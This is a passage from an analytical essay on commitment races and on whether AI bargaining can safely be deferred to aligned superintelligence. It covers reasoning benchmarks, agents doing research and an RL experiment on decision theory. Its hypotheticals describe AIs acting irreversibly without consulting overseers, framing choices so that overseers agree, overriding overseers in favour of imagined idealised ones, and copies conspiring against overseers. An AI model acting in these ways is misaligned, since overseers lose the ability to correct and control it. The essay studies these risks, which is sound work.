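Models have become very good at decision theory questions that have agreed answers. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. In Newcomb-like problems, an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, or someone has predicted the choice. One question might be what evidential decision theory recommends to an AI playing a game against its own copy.

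The test, now called DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked independently. Another 130 questions ask about a model's own attitudes and have no correct answers, so they aren't scored. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, random guessing would get 40 per cent of the scored questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent right, which means about eight errors.

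This result is evidence that language models can follow decision theory. But the questions cover only cases where an agent's behaviour is accurately predicted, or where it deals with copies or near-copies of itself. The two AIs in Kokotajlo's story were not copies, and both could have scored 100 per cent on these questions. They went to war because they had different ideas of fairness and didn't know it, and that problem has no agreed answer that a multiple-choice question could test.

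DTBench is one of three tests in the index. Another, LMCA, measures how well models judge arguments on conceptual topics, including decision theory and the risks of AI. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument overall and on criteria such as correctness, strength and how central a point it attacks. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Since the experts don't fully agree with one another, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

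The remaining test, ACCoRD, checks for contradictions. For example, one instance of a model might estimate the probability that two AIs will make incompatible demands, and another instance the probability that they will do so *and* go to war. The second estimate shouldn't be higher than the first. A model can pass with estimates that are consistent but wrong, but if its estimates contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. The index uses 567 constraints of this general kind that Cooper and colleagues checked by hand.

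LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index and the other two tests 20 per cent each, so the highest achievable score is roughly 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate from this trend that LMCA will begin to saturate about a year later.

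The steady rise supports the idea that general competence carries over. So do earlier results on a smaller version of the dataset, where models that were better at other things were generally also better at this. In that test, models ranked pairs of arguments against the same position. A model that put a pair in the wrong order received a penalty equal to the difference between the experts' ratings, so reversing two arguments rated 0.9 and 0.2 gave a penalty of 0.7. The average penalty was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.146 for GPT-4o (2024), and 0.080 for GPT-5 (August 2025).

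But the gains from reasoning models didn't clearly carry over. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which has helped them greatly in mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without this kind of reasoning. It helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one, and the differences were mostly small. Their best guess is that developers train it mainly on problems with easily checkable answers, and that the benefit doesn't extend to conceptual questions. This is some of the most direct evidence for the checkability argument, although it depends on that guess and concerns models from 2025.

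In one example from the dataset, someone claims to have derived a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision.

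Mistakes like this would be dangerous in bargaining theory, where small differences between conditions matter a lot. An AI might accept "I will refuse all unfair demands, so nobody has a reason to make them" without noticing that this is true only if the others know about the refusal in time.

A perfect score on LMCA would mean that a model judges arguments as these experts do, but the experts haven't solved commitment races themselves, so it would leave open whether the model could. One of the experts, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments and was the only rater for many of them. Some of a model's agreement with the experts may also come from recognising style. In the earlier dataset, arguments written by models were disproportionately weak and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well that way.

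### Tests of bargaining

There is less evidence about bargaining between different AIs. Some recent models consider that a similar AI will probably reason as they do, which seems to help them cooperate with identical copies. Tim Chan, who wrote *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), cautions in a comment on another experiment that this is an inclination and not yet an ability. Cooperation at a distance between different models also requires them to predict each other, possibly very well. Others may exploit a model that cooperates simply because it expects them to reason as it does, and Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

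The distinction matters for the argument that agents who share a decision procedure will avoid a crash. A model may endorse that argument and still be unable to tell whether the AI it faces shares its procedure. If the model wrongly assumes so, it will swerve for a rival that never considered swerving.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing for a narrower kind of mistake. In its agenda, it proposes looking for cases where models endorse actions that would unwisely rule out SPIs, or fail to reason clearly about SPIs when they are relevant. In a guide to these tests, DiGiovanni tries to define which answers are unambiguously bad, so that the results don't depend on disputed views about how AIs should bargain. The Center calls its work so far initial, and is still building a separate benchmark for how well models understand SPIs.

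In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports that he and his colleagues have found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of context. He calls this anecdotal and adds that models do help with some conceptual tasks, whose number might soon grow quickly. He and his colleagues know the subject well and have tried using models for it, but the agenda gives no error rate and predates several newer models. He also expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. Even a rare failure would matter if it locked in a commitment.

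### Proofs and research papers

Mathematical proofs, by contrast, can be checked by machine. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*), many of them with machine-checked proofs. Every step of such a proof is written in a formal language, and a simple program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. A reader who trusts the program and agrees that the theorem is stated correctly doesn't need to trust the AI. The program can't show that a theorem is interesting, but it does catch errors in the proof, whether the AI made them by mistake or to deceive.

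Agents have done much worse at research that calls for judgement about what to investigate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for computing, and free access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

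The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The papers did best on originality, where one scored 3 out of 4 and the other scored 2.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Over dozens of rounds of revision, they asked AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the work. So they failed only partly because they couldn't see what was wrong. An AI might likewise learn that its approach to bargaining has a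 flaw, acknowledge the flaw, and keep using the approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. However, neither question was about bargaining. A different system produced OpenAI's proofs, so the contrast may partly reflect differences between the systems. Still, the agents in this study could run experiments to test their ideas. An AI working out how to treat a rival it has never met, in a conflict that can happen only once, has less evidence to work from.

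### Recognising a correct answer

If an AI claimed to have solved commitment races, people would have to decide whether to believe it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general problem of evaluating an AI's work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). People can inspect its results or look for reasons to trust the process that produced them. Both are easier when experiments or formal proofs can expose mistakes, so he considers conceptual research especially prone to what he calls evaluation failures.

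DiGiovanni expects the two main obstacles to handing SPI research over to AIs to be evaluation failures and a shortage of the data and tedious work needed to make AIs useful for it. He worries less about sabotage, because even a misaligned AI could benefit from SPIs and has no obvious reason to spoil the research.

Wei Dai has asked the more basic question of what philosophical reasoning is and how an AI could be made to do it well. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he suggests, among other things, that philosophy resembles a debate with no natural end. Any argument may have a counterargument that nobody has thought of yet, so even a long period of agreement doesn't prove that a question is settled. The solution proposed in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* met such a counterargument within days. A superintelligence would presumably have found it sooner,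 but it would have the same difficulty ruling out further ones.

Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, because they think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Few of the great philosophical debates have ever been settled, but both sides usually agree about which arguments matter, and textbooks teach those arguments. An AI could therefore help by pointing out flaws in a proposed solution, even if neither it nor anyone else could certify the solution. They acknowledge that a long argument can contain a mistake that nobody finds, and consider this at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere.

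They also observe that where people agree on what makes an answer true, a powerful AI needs only to be aligned to reach correct judgements, at least in principle, because it will try to find the right answer and there are known ways to tell when it has succeeded. In philosophy, it is less clear what trying would involve. An aligned AI could sincerely look for the best way to bargain but settle on the one its training had taught it to find convincing.

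### From present models to a superintelligence

None of these tests involves a superintelligence, and they are weak evidence of what one could do. Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia, for example, is no reason to expect a superintelligence to make a similar one. Two years ago, the best models were far worse at all of this. After several more improvements of that size, a system might learn bargaining theory from first principles, notice the gaps in its own training and invent better ways of checking its conclusions.

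High scores are equally weak evidence that a model could solve commitment races. A model that answers every DTBench question correctly has mastered what decision theorists already agree about, but a solution would have to come from outside that knowledge. Predicting counterparts may also remain difficult as AIs become more intelligent. A superintelligence would easily model a present-day AI, but it might have to bargain with another superintelligence, which would be correspondingly harder to model.

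The evidence is more informative about the AIs that come before superintelligence, because they will probably resemble current ones more closely. For these AIs, the relative timing of different abilities matters. Cooper and colleagues built their index because they think that whether we deal with the risks of AI in time depends largely on how early AIs can help with the necessary thinking, compared with how early they become dangerous. If AIs could make irrevocable commitments on behalf of a company or a government in 2028, but couldn't reason reliably about such commitments until 2030, the second assumption would be true of the AIs of 2030, but earlier AIs would already have been making commitments for two years. If the order were reversed, the AIs could warn us before anyone had given them the power to do much harm.

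The present trend doesn't clearly favour either order. If the estimate for LMCA is right, models will judge conceptual arguments about as well as the experts by the second half of 2027, which is sooner than many sceptics would have guessed. But the agents' handling of their reviews suggests that an AI can judge other people's arguments well and still be unable to come up with a good way of bargaining. Cooper and colleagues have a method for scoring arguments that models write themselves and hope to add it to the index.

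## What alignment would have to include

An AI that understood bargaining perfectly could still bargain badly on our behalf if it had the wrong attitude to risk or the wrong idea of what counts as evidence. The third assumption behind the case for deferral is that alignment covers these attitudes to risk and evidence. The fourth is that asking the overseers would catch any remaining errors. Both assumptions depend on how broadly we define "aligned".

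### Trying and succeeding

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, splits alignment into intent alignment and capability robustness, where the AI performs well by its own standards once it is deployed. An AI with both takes no action that we would consider catastrophic. An AI with only intent alignment might want a fair peace for its overseers and still blunder into a war.

An AI that learned to negotiate against a fixed set of opponents could easily lose its robustness once its rivals adapt to it. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues more generally that an extremely capable task solver probably won't be cooperative if its design treats the world as a fixed, outside source of feedback, because deploying AI changes the world it learned from.

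In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni used Hubinger's split to ask when intent-aligned AIs might still fight each other. Their post for the Center on Long-Term Risk concerns "unendorsed" conflict, which the human overseer, at the time of deployment, would not have endorsed on reflection. Approving an attack in a panic does not count as endorsing it. If overseers would endorse a war even on reflection, the problem lies with them, and making their AI more aligned will not help.

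They set out the possibilities as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace what has to go wrong before an accident happens. Unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned AIs requires two things:

- The AIs lack some skill needed for cooperation, or have misunderstood a preference of their overseers that bears on cooperation.
- Consulting the overseers doesn't prevent the conflict.

Some of the overseers' preferences are about outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be. Others are about method, such as how they would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. An AI could know exactly how much its overseers dread a war without knowing how they would want it to choose a prior probability.

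The tree is reassuring because disaster requires both an error by the AI and a failure of consultation to catch it. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of lacking a skill it needs and an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading a preference, the chance of at least one of these errors is 19 per cent. If consultation catches nine in ten such errors, the chance of disaster falls to 1.9 per cent. But that assumes the overseers are good at spotting their AI's mistakes. If they share half of its blind spots, consultation catches only half of the errors, and the chance of disaster is 9.5 per cent.

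### How asking can fail

An intent-aligned AI should try to find out what its overseers want, and it has good reason to check with them before doing something irreversible. It may still fail to avert the disaster, even if it acts in good faith.

An AI may not realise that it needs to ask its overseers what they want. Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid and has heard its overseers say for years that they will never pay blackmailers. It infers that they would accept any blackout rather than pay. A blackmailer then threatens to cut power to the hospitals. The AI consults its overseers only when it is less than 95 per cent sure of what they want, and it is 99 per cent sure that they would want it to refuse. It therefore refuses without asking them, and the hospitals lose power.

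Speed also makes oversight difficult. A company's board might let its AI sign contracts without approval because competitors' AIs reply in seconds. If the AI conducts 10,000 negotiations a day and the board reviews a random 1 per cent of them, a single ruinous commitment has a 99 per cent chance of going through unreviewed. The AI could flag dangerous commitments, but the board would then be relying on it to recognise them. The board would not have lost control of the AI in any ordinary sense, since the AI would be following its instruction to move fast.

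Even with plenty of time, the overseers may approve something they would reject on reflection. In Kokotajlo's story, two AIs went to war over different definitions of bullying. They could have asked their makers at every step, but a maker who had heard only of Nash's bargaining solution would have approved it.

The overseers' judgement may also depend on the AI. Suppose it describes an ultimatum as "a 90 per cent chance of gaining 20 units", and mentions the 10 per cent chance of war further down. Every statement is true, and the overseers agree, but they might have refused if the AI had mentioned the war first. After years of advice from the same AI, they may have adopted its view of bargaining so fully that asking them adds almost nothing. This could happen without the AI intending it. Competition could have a similar effect, by favouring overseers whose opinions help them win rather than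 those whose opinions are well considered.

A full explanation can itself do harm, because some threats work only on those who have examined them, as in the story of the civilisation that found a hostile AI in its simulations. Suppose an AI has to determine whether its overseers would want it to study distant superintelligences in detail. To give them an informed choice, it would have to do some of that studying first and tell them what it learned. The overseers can decide in advance that it should leave the subject alone, but they must do so without knowing much about it.

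The failures above can occur even when the AI means well and overseers are available. Someone could also make the commitment before any consultation is possible.

### Views that define a mistake

In the blackmail case, the overseers can recognise the mistake once they see it, because they didn't want the hospitals to lose power. In 2025, DiGiovanni discussed a harder class of cases, in which it isn't clear what would count as a mistake. These cases involve what he calls *wisdom concepts*. Our views on these concepts help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, and no objective test clearly shows which views are correct.

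He introduces them with a caricature. AlignedBot is as capable as possible in every field that offers objective feedback, and it has already made the world safe. Two copies of it start to discuss acausal trade. One asks the other how likely it is that distant superintelligences who love pointy shapes make decisions in a similar way to AlignedBot. The second copy answers 0.213 and gives an extremely elaborate justification. Asked to defend the principles behind this number, it says that they have worked well in the past. The first replies that such principles are how one judges whether something worked. They consider asking more copies of themselves, and notice that they *are* the copies who were asked. Finally, they turn to records of their developers' beliefs, intending to idealise those beliefs, and realise that they don't know what "idealise" means.

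The standards of rational belief are one wisdom concept. Suppose two AIs with identical values can each ask a stranger for 50 of 100 units, which the stranger will accept, or for 70, which leads to a war worth −100 if the stranger refuses. One AI starts with a prior of 92 per cent that strangers give way, so demanding 70 is worth 56.4 to it, and it does so. The other starts at 85 per cent, which makes the same demand worth 44.5, so it asks for 50. If the first ends up at war, we could call this bad luck or a catastrophic mistake, depending on whether 92 per cent was a reasonable prior. More evidence would normally settle the matter, but a bargainer may have strategic reasons not to look at evidence about its counterpart.

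Another is anthropics, the study of what to infer from the fact that one exists and observes what one does. Suppose two theories of the universe are equally plausible, but one implies a hundred times as many civilisations like ours. One school of thought holds that our existence favours the crowded universe by 100 to 1, raising its probability to about 99 per cent. Another holds that the probability stays at 50 per cent. Suppose also that an AI can spend 6 units on accommodating the wishes of distant civilisations, and gets 10 back if the universe is crowded and nothing otherwise. Its expected net gain is 3.9 units according to the first school and −1 according to the second. The AI can't find out which school is right by gathering more data, because both accept the same observations.

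Decision theory belongs on the list for similar reasons. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leaves with $1,000 may say that she chose rationally and that the predictor happened to reward irrationality. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls it strange that the correct theory of rationality could produce worse outcomes, and holds that a correct theory should endorse its own use. Causal decision theorists traditionally answer that taking both boxes is better whatever the boxes contain, so the two sides are judging success by different standards. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) judges theories by whether an agent would want to bind itself to them beforehand, but grants that people disagree about what it means for a decision theory to behave optimally.

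These disputes can affect proposals that look purely technical. A safe Pareto improvement may require an AI to bargain exactly as it *would have* if the other side had refused to take part. Defining that requires a view about impossible situations, since a program given a particular input could not have done anything else. If two AIs interpret "would have" differently, one may reject an improvement that the other offered in good faith.

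DiGiovanni claims that the first AIs we defer to need suitable starting attitudes, not that humans must settle all this first. His reason is that those AIs will shape what their successors decide. If the first AIs' attitudes are bad, their further reflection might only build on the error. He considers it an open question how far good behaviour and competence in fields we can check carry over to sharing our attitudes in fields that nobody can check.

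### Bound to a wiser self

An AI might try to avoid this trouble by committing to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself, as of today, would have wanted. That protects it from later pressure without tying it to its present opinions about bargaining, but the AI still has to define "maximally wise." In DiGiovanni's example, the AI defines the wise version as having the AI's current list of hypotheses, principles for setting priors and picture of what exists, presumably with far better reasoning.

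This definition assumes Bayesianism. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a single probability and updates it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Suppose the AI's principles give it a 90 per cent prior that a certain kind of rival will accept a demand for 70, and that refusal leads to war, which is worth −100. The expected value of the demand is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 100 = 53. This is more than the 50 the AI could have had safely, so its wiser self, as defined, demands 70.

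Years later, the AI stops believing that it should express ignorance as a single probability. It now puts the probability somewhere between 60 and 95 per cent, and thinks that when the stakes are this high it should choose the option with the best worst case. Demanding 70 is worth 61.5 at 95 per cent but only 2 at 60 per cent, while asking for 50 is worth 50 throughout that range. The AI would therefore now ask for 50, but its commitment doesn't let it. It has promised to obey an imaginary adviser who still reasons from priors, and it no longer believes that its own prior of 90 per cent meant anything.

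The AI meant to commit itself to acting wisely, but it committed itself to one theory of wisdom. It did so while remembering what its overseers wanted and making no arithmetic error. The same mistake can happen with a less ambitious theory. In DiGiovanni's simpler example, Alice worries about too much conflict with Bob and commits to accepting any offer above 20 per cent. She has never thought of refusing unfair offers some of the time. If she had, she would have preferred that policy, and it would have increased her bargaining power.

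Open-minded updatelessness helps Alice because it lets an agent revise its plans when it thinks of a new possibility, but it doesn't obviously help an AI that has changed its mind about probability itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest a broader version, in which the agent may adopt any refinement that a maximally wise variant of itself would endorse. Nobody has yet specified that variant satisfactorily. Too narrow a definition would leave the AI stuck with today's philosophical views, while too loose a one would make it vulnerable to drift or manipulation. For example, a clever rival might persuade it that surrendering is the wise refinement. DiGiovanni asks, but doesn't answer, what minimal specification would be good enough to lock in, given the downsides of refining it further.

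### Why a decision theory may not correct itself

A superintelligence with a bad decision theory might notice that it was losing and switch to a better one, but we can only partly rely on this if it starts with causal decision theory.

Suppose an AI knows that someone will copy it at noon, and that the two copies will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Under causal decision theory, the AI should rewrite itself before noon so that it will cooperate with its copy, because this will cause both copies to cooperate and both will gain. If it hasn't done so by noon, each copy can still rewrite itself, but under the same theory it should not. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that causal decision theory treats the copies as causally independent, and so leaves out the logical fact that if one rewrites itself, the other will too.

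A causal agent therefore rewrites itself to stop using causal decision theory (CDT) with predictors that study it after the rewrite, but keeps using it with those that studied it before. The result is called "son of CDT". Suppose a predictor studies the AI on Monday and fills the two boxes of Newcomb's problem, and the AI first gets a chance to rewrite itself on Tuesday. The rewritten AI will take one box from any predictor that studies it from then on, but it will still take both of Monday's boxes. Nothing the AI does on Tuesday can affect what was put in those boxes, so by its own causal standard the new design has no flaw.

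*Acausal safety*, a proposal for funding a research team, gives this self-consistency as a reason for concern. The proposal considers it plausible that AIs will lean towards causal decision theory for spurious reasons at a time when it matters. Such an AI would ignore any connection with a rival that doesn't run through its own later influence. The hope that capable agents will converge and swerve together relies on those connections. People disagree about whether ignoring them is an error. But if an AI ignores them and its overseers would, on reflection, count them, the AI will not discover the difference by checking how well it is doing.

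The argument applies only to agents that judge any replacement for their decision theory by the theory they already have. People don't usually do this. A philosopher who gives up causal decision theory does so because an argument persuaded her, not because she calculated that giving it up would cause her to be richer. An AI might also judge decision theories by doing philosophy. Current language models seem better suited to this than a machine built around one formula, because they learned from a great deal of human argument. If so, an AI's choice of decision theory would depend on which arguments it finds persuasive, and training can also change that.

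### An experiment with copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note, reports a small demonstration with Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model to repeat whatever earned high scores. Kimi played games against copies of itself, framed as stories about market stalls, races and mountaineering. In the basic version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

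The training sampled 16 attempts at each game, scored each attempt by how its choice would have fared against the others' choices, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If nine in ten attempts in a large group cooperate, cooperators average 0.8 and defectors 1.8, so training reinforces defection. It keeps doing so until the group's average score falls to near 0, although the average would have been 1 if every attempt had cooperated.

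No training prompt mentioned decision theory, but after training the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked for its favourite. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, the decision theory test, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The model also said 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a twin was irrational, which it had never said before training.

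The model's knowledge of decision theory hardly changed. It still answered just under 90 per cent of DTBench's factual questions correctly, and a participant in the discussion under the note describes the loss as barely distinguishable from noise. But the model had come to a different view of which theory was right, and a test of knowledge would not have revealed that change. The third assumption has to bridge this gap between knowing decision theory and holding the right view of it.

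The experiment shows only that this can happen. Its designers chose a very simple setting to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models on anything so close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and in more varied training the pressure might be much weaker. Developers could also counter this pressure by giving each copy the whole team's reward, so that cooperation scores better than defection. The trend among stronger models currently runs the other way, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each naming functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, in 100 answers out of 100. These answers may not express a settled attitude, though. One commenter suspects that models tell people who ask about obscure decision theories what they want to hear.

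According to the note, misaligned copies of an AI might find it harder to conspire against their overseers if they follow causal decision theory. A developer might then have a safety reason to encourage causal reasoning, even though it makes bargaining with strangers riskier.

Choosing a decision theory doesn't settle what an AI should do, because the answer can also depend on its prior about itself. For example, an AI that follows evidential decision theory might meet its twin in the game above. Both have the same probability of cooperating, but the AI doesn't know what it is. If the AI is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, its own choice tells it what its twin will choose, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. If it considers every probability equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate that the twin will cooperate only to two thirds, and defecting lowers it to one third.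 Cooperating is then worth ⅔ − ⅓, or ⅓, and defecting is worth ⅓ × 2, or ⅔, so the theory recommends defecting. Under one standard prior, which somewhat favours the extremes, the two options are worth the same.

### What a fully aligned AI would do

A supporter of deferral can fairly object that these examples all describe AIs that are only partly aligned. An AI that wanted what we want would know that anthropics and decision theory are unsettled, and that we don't want it to stake the future on its own answers. It would reflect in the way we would endorse and ask us before doing anything irreversible. By this standard, the AI that committed to obeying a Bayesian version of itself made an obvious mistake, and a superintelligence that had read DiGiovanni's example would not repeat it. One commenter on the Kimi experiment wondered whether the model, if told about its training, would regard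 that training as an illegitimate influence and return to its earlier views, which a fully aligned AI might do routinely.

This reply is right about such an AI. DiGiovanni allows that successful intent alignment might include the right attitudes by definition. His difficulty is that we can't observe whether an AI meets that definition. We can observe that it obeys us, hasn't seized power and does excellent work in fields where we can check it. But two AIs could have the same spotless record even if one regarded its prior as a provisional guess and the other regarded its prior as common sense. They would behave identically until the first irreversible decision that depended on the prior. Including more in "aligned" therefore makes the case for deferral look stronger, but it also makes it harder to know whether we have an aligned AI.

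The reply does reduce what we have to get right. We would need to teach an AI to notice when a decision depends on a theory of anthropics and can't be reversed, but we wouldn't need to give it the correct theory. This seems much easier to teach, and it fits DiGiovanni's suggestion that thinking "just at a high level" in advance may be enough for some concepts.

An aligned AI would have to be very reliable at recognising irreversible steps that depend on open questions. Suppose it faces 20 such steps and recognises each with a probability of 95 per cent. If its oversights are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that it misses at least one. With a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. Not every oversight would be a disaster, but some of these steps are hard to recognise. Launching a weapon is plainly irreversible, while adopting a definition of "wise" or reading a rival's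 source code seems more routine.

### Instructions, values and reflection

People may mean quite different things when they call an AI aligned. This example compares three such AIs. Each represents a country in talks with a rival's AI, and each is considering the commitment to its maximally wise self, defined in Bayesian terms.

The first AI follows instructions. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that this kind of alignment seems to leave room for correcting errors if AI progresses fairly slowly. The overseers can ask the AI why it wants the commitment, tell it to wait, and change their minds later, which is a great advantage when nobody knows the right answer. But instructions have gaps, and the AI's own attitudes fill them. "Get us a fair deal" leaves open which idea of fairness to use. "Never bind yourself without permission" works only if the AI sees its new definition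 of wisdom as a way of binding itself. An AI that does only what it is told might also keep its doubts to itself because nobody asked for them.

The second AI shares our values and acts on them without waiting for orders. It is as averse to war as we are, so it won't risk one merely because war would do little harm to goals of its own. But these values only rank outcomes. The AI can't work out from them how likely an outcome is, or whether a rival's similarity to itself is a reason to cooperate. Two people who share all these values can still disagree about Newcomb's problem. This AI may also be harder to stop, because if it is confident that the commitment serves our values, it may conclude that we object only because we misunderstand what we care about. We could count attitudes to evidence and choice among our values, but most of us have never formed the views that the AI would then have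 to copy.

A third AI defers to what we would conclude after idealised reflection, in the spirit of Christiano's proposal. In principle this covers everything. For example, if the AI can't tell whether we would still want it tied to Bayesianism after long thought, it holds off. But it needs an account of that reflection, which puts it in AlignedBot's position. It might imagine us thinking for a thousand years, knowing every relevant fact, or freed from our biases, and these versions of us might disagree. It can't give us every fact, even in imagination, so it must choose which ones are essential. If it chooses badly, it could override its actual overseers in favour of imagined ones.

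Perhaps we could start with the first kind and let it build one of the others. A comment under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* proposes telling an instruction-following AI to align itself with the combined goals of humanity. This may well be better than writing those goals down by hand, but the AI's initial attitudes would still be decisive, because it has to interpret the order and decide when it has succeeded, and after that point the overseers may no longer be able to take the order back. In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, the post's author accepts that such an AI would help to some degree, but doesn't see how it could remove the urgency of analysing these goals now.

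A mixture looks safer than any one of the three. An AI could use its best estimate of our idealised views to decide what to propose, while its living overseers keep a veto over anything irreversible. A bad theory of reflection would then do lasting harm only if overseers who were free to refuse also accepted a proposal based on it. This arrangement would slow the AI down, and the overseers would sometimes veto good ideas.

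### Wisdom that humans cannot follow

The veto raises an objection to the whole project of making AIs wise. If an AI's philosophical judgement surpasses ours, some of its conclusions will strike us as absurd, and we may be unable to follow the reasoning behind them. To us, it would look much the same as an AI whose philosophy had gone wrong. The 0.213 in AlignedBot's answer could be a profound insight or complete nonsense, and the long justification doesn't help anyone who can't assess it. If overseers approve such conclusions on trust, consulting them is a formality, but if they reject everything they can't follow, they lose the benefit of the AI's extra wisdom in the decisions where they most need it.

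Part of the answer is to treat arguments differently according to what they recommend. If an AI gives a reason for *not* binding itself that its overseers can't understand, they can usually accept it with little risk, because they can reconsider later. They should reject such a reason when it supports a permanent commitment. People could adopt this rule today, without a theory of wisdom.

It would also help if the overseers could understand more than they can now. DiGiovanni's list of wisdom concepts is partly a programme for human study. He hopes that thinking about them early, or agreeing on some norms, would make the people closest to advanced AI less likely to adopt bad philosophy under competitive pressure. But study won't let humans keep up with a superintelligence indefinitely. At some point they would have to choose between forgoing a commitment they don't understand and making it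 on the AI's word, possibly while a less scrupulous rival is making its own.

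## Who might be bound before a superintelligence can help

The fifth assumption behind the case for deferral is that a superintelligence can help before anyone makes an irreversible commitment. Many parties could make one first, and they differ in how firmly they can bind themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) counts even a change to one's own values or decision theory as a commitment. By that standard, a teenager's vow and a machine that retaliates automatically are both commitments, although a superintelligence could presumably persuade the teenager to abandon her vow.

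Commitments that a superintelligence could cancel tend to be weak, because a commitment influences others only if they expect it to last. But such a commitment can still influence them if they are unsure whether it has been cancelled. Suppose a country has promised to retaliate against blackmail. A blackmailer would gain 20 if the promise has lapsed and lose 100 if it hasn't, so blackmail is worth trying only if the blackmailer is more than 83 per cent sure that it has lapsed. A promise that a superintelligence might have cancelled therefore still deters most blackmailers. But a blackmailer who is 90 per cent sure that the promise has lapsed will go ahead, and if the promise still holds, the country will retaliate, with disastrous results.

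### Individuals

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time, because otherwise he would have had to judge everything since from the standpoint of someone who had only just learned of the idea. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which was harmless because toddlers can't hold their breath for long.

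People know that other people's vows are weak. During a board game, a friend of Kokotajlo's vowed to make him lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move, and Kokotajlo made the move anyway. A person's resolution is therefore not very credible or hard to reverse, so a later superintelligence would have little to undo.

This could change once people can have an AI enforce their resolutions. A company's founder might decide never to yield to threats and instruct her AI to hold her to this, even if she later begs it to stop. A superintelligence could later persuade her that this was a mistake, but she might no longer be able to undo it.

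### Developers

A developer binds an AI by giving it a rule that it can't set aside. DiGiovanni gives an example in CLR's agenda. To prevent misalignment, some developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity. The surviving AI still cares about what its developers cared about, so an enemy can threaten, for example, to create and torture simulated people. Adopting a surrogate goal might deflect the threat, but it would change the AI's values, and no humans are left to approve the change.

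The developers can rewrite the rule in an afternoon while they are alive. After they die, the rule can no longer be changed, and that is also when the AI needs an exception. A superintelligence could warn them beforehand if it thought of the problem. But if it is itself subject to the rule and notices the gap only after the war, it will be too late to add the exception.

DiGiovanni proposes an exception to the rule that would allow the change if it is a surrogate goal and the AI can't possibly check with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The AI would still have to judge both conditions correctly, and an enemy might cut its communications to make it believe it couldn't reach humans. The AI might also not need the exception if it adopted a policy of conceding to the harmless threat as readily as to the original one, which arguably leaves its values unchanged.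 Whether the rule forbids such a policy depends on its wording, which was chosen with other problems in mind.

Outsiders may not find such a rule very credible, since a published policy doesn't prove how a company trained its AI. But the rule can still do damage, because the AI follows it whether or not anyone else believes it will.

### Governments

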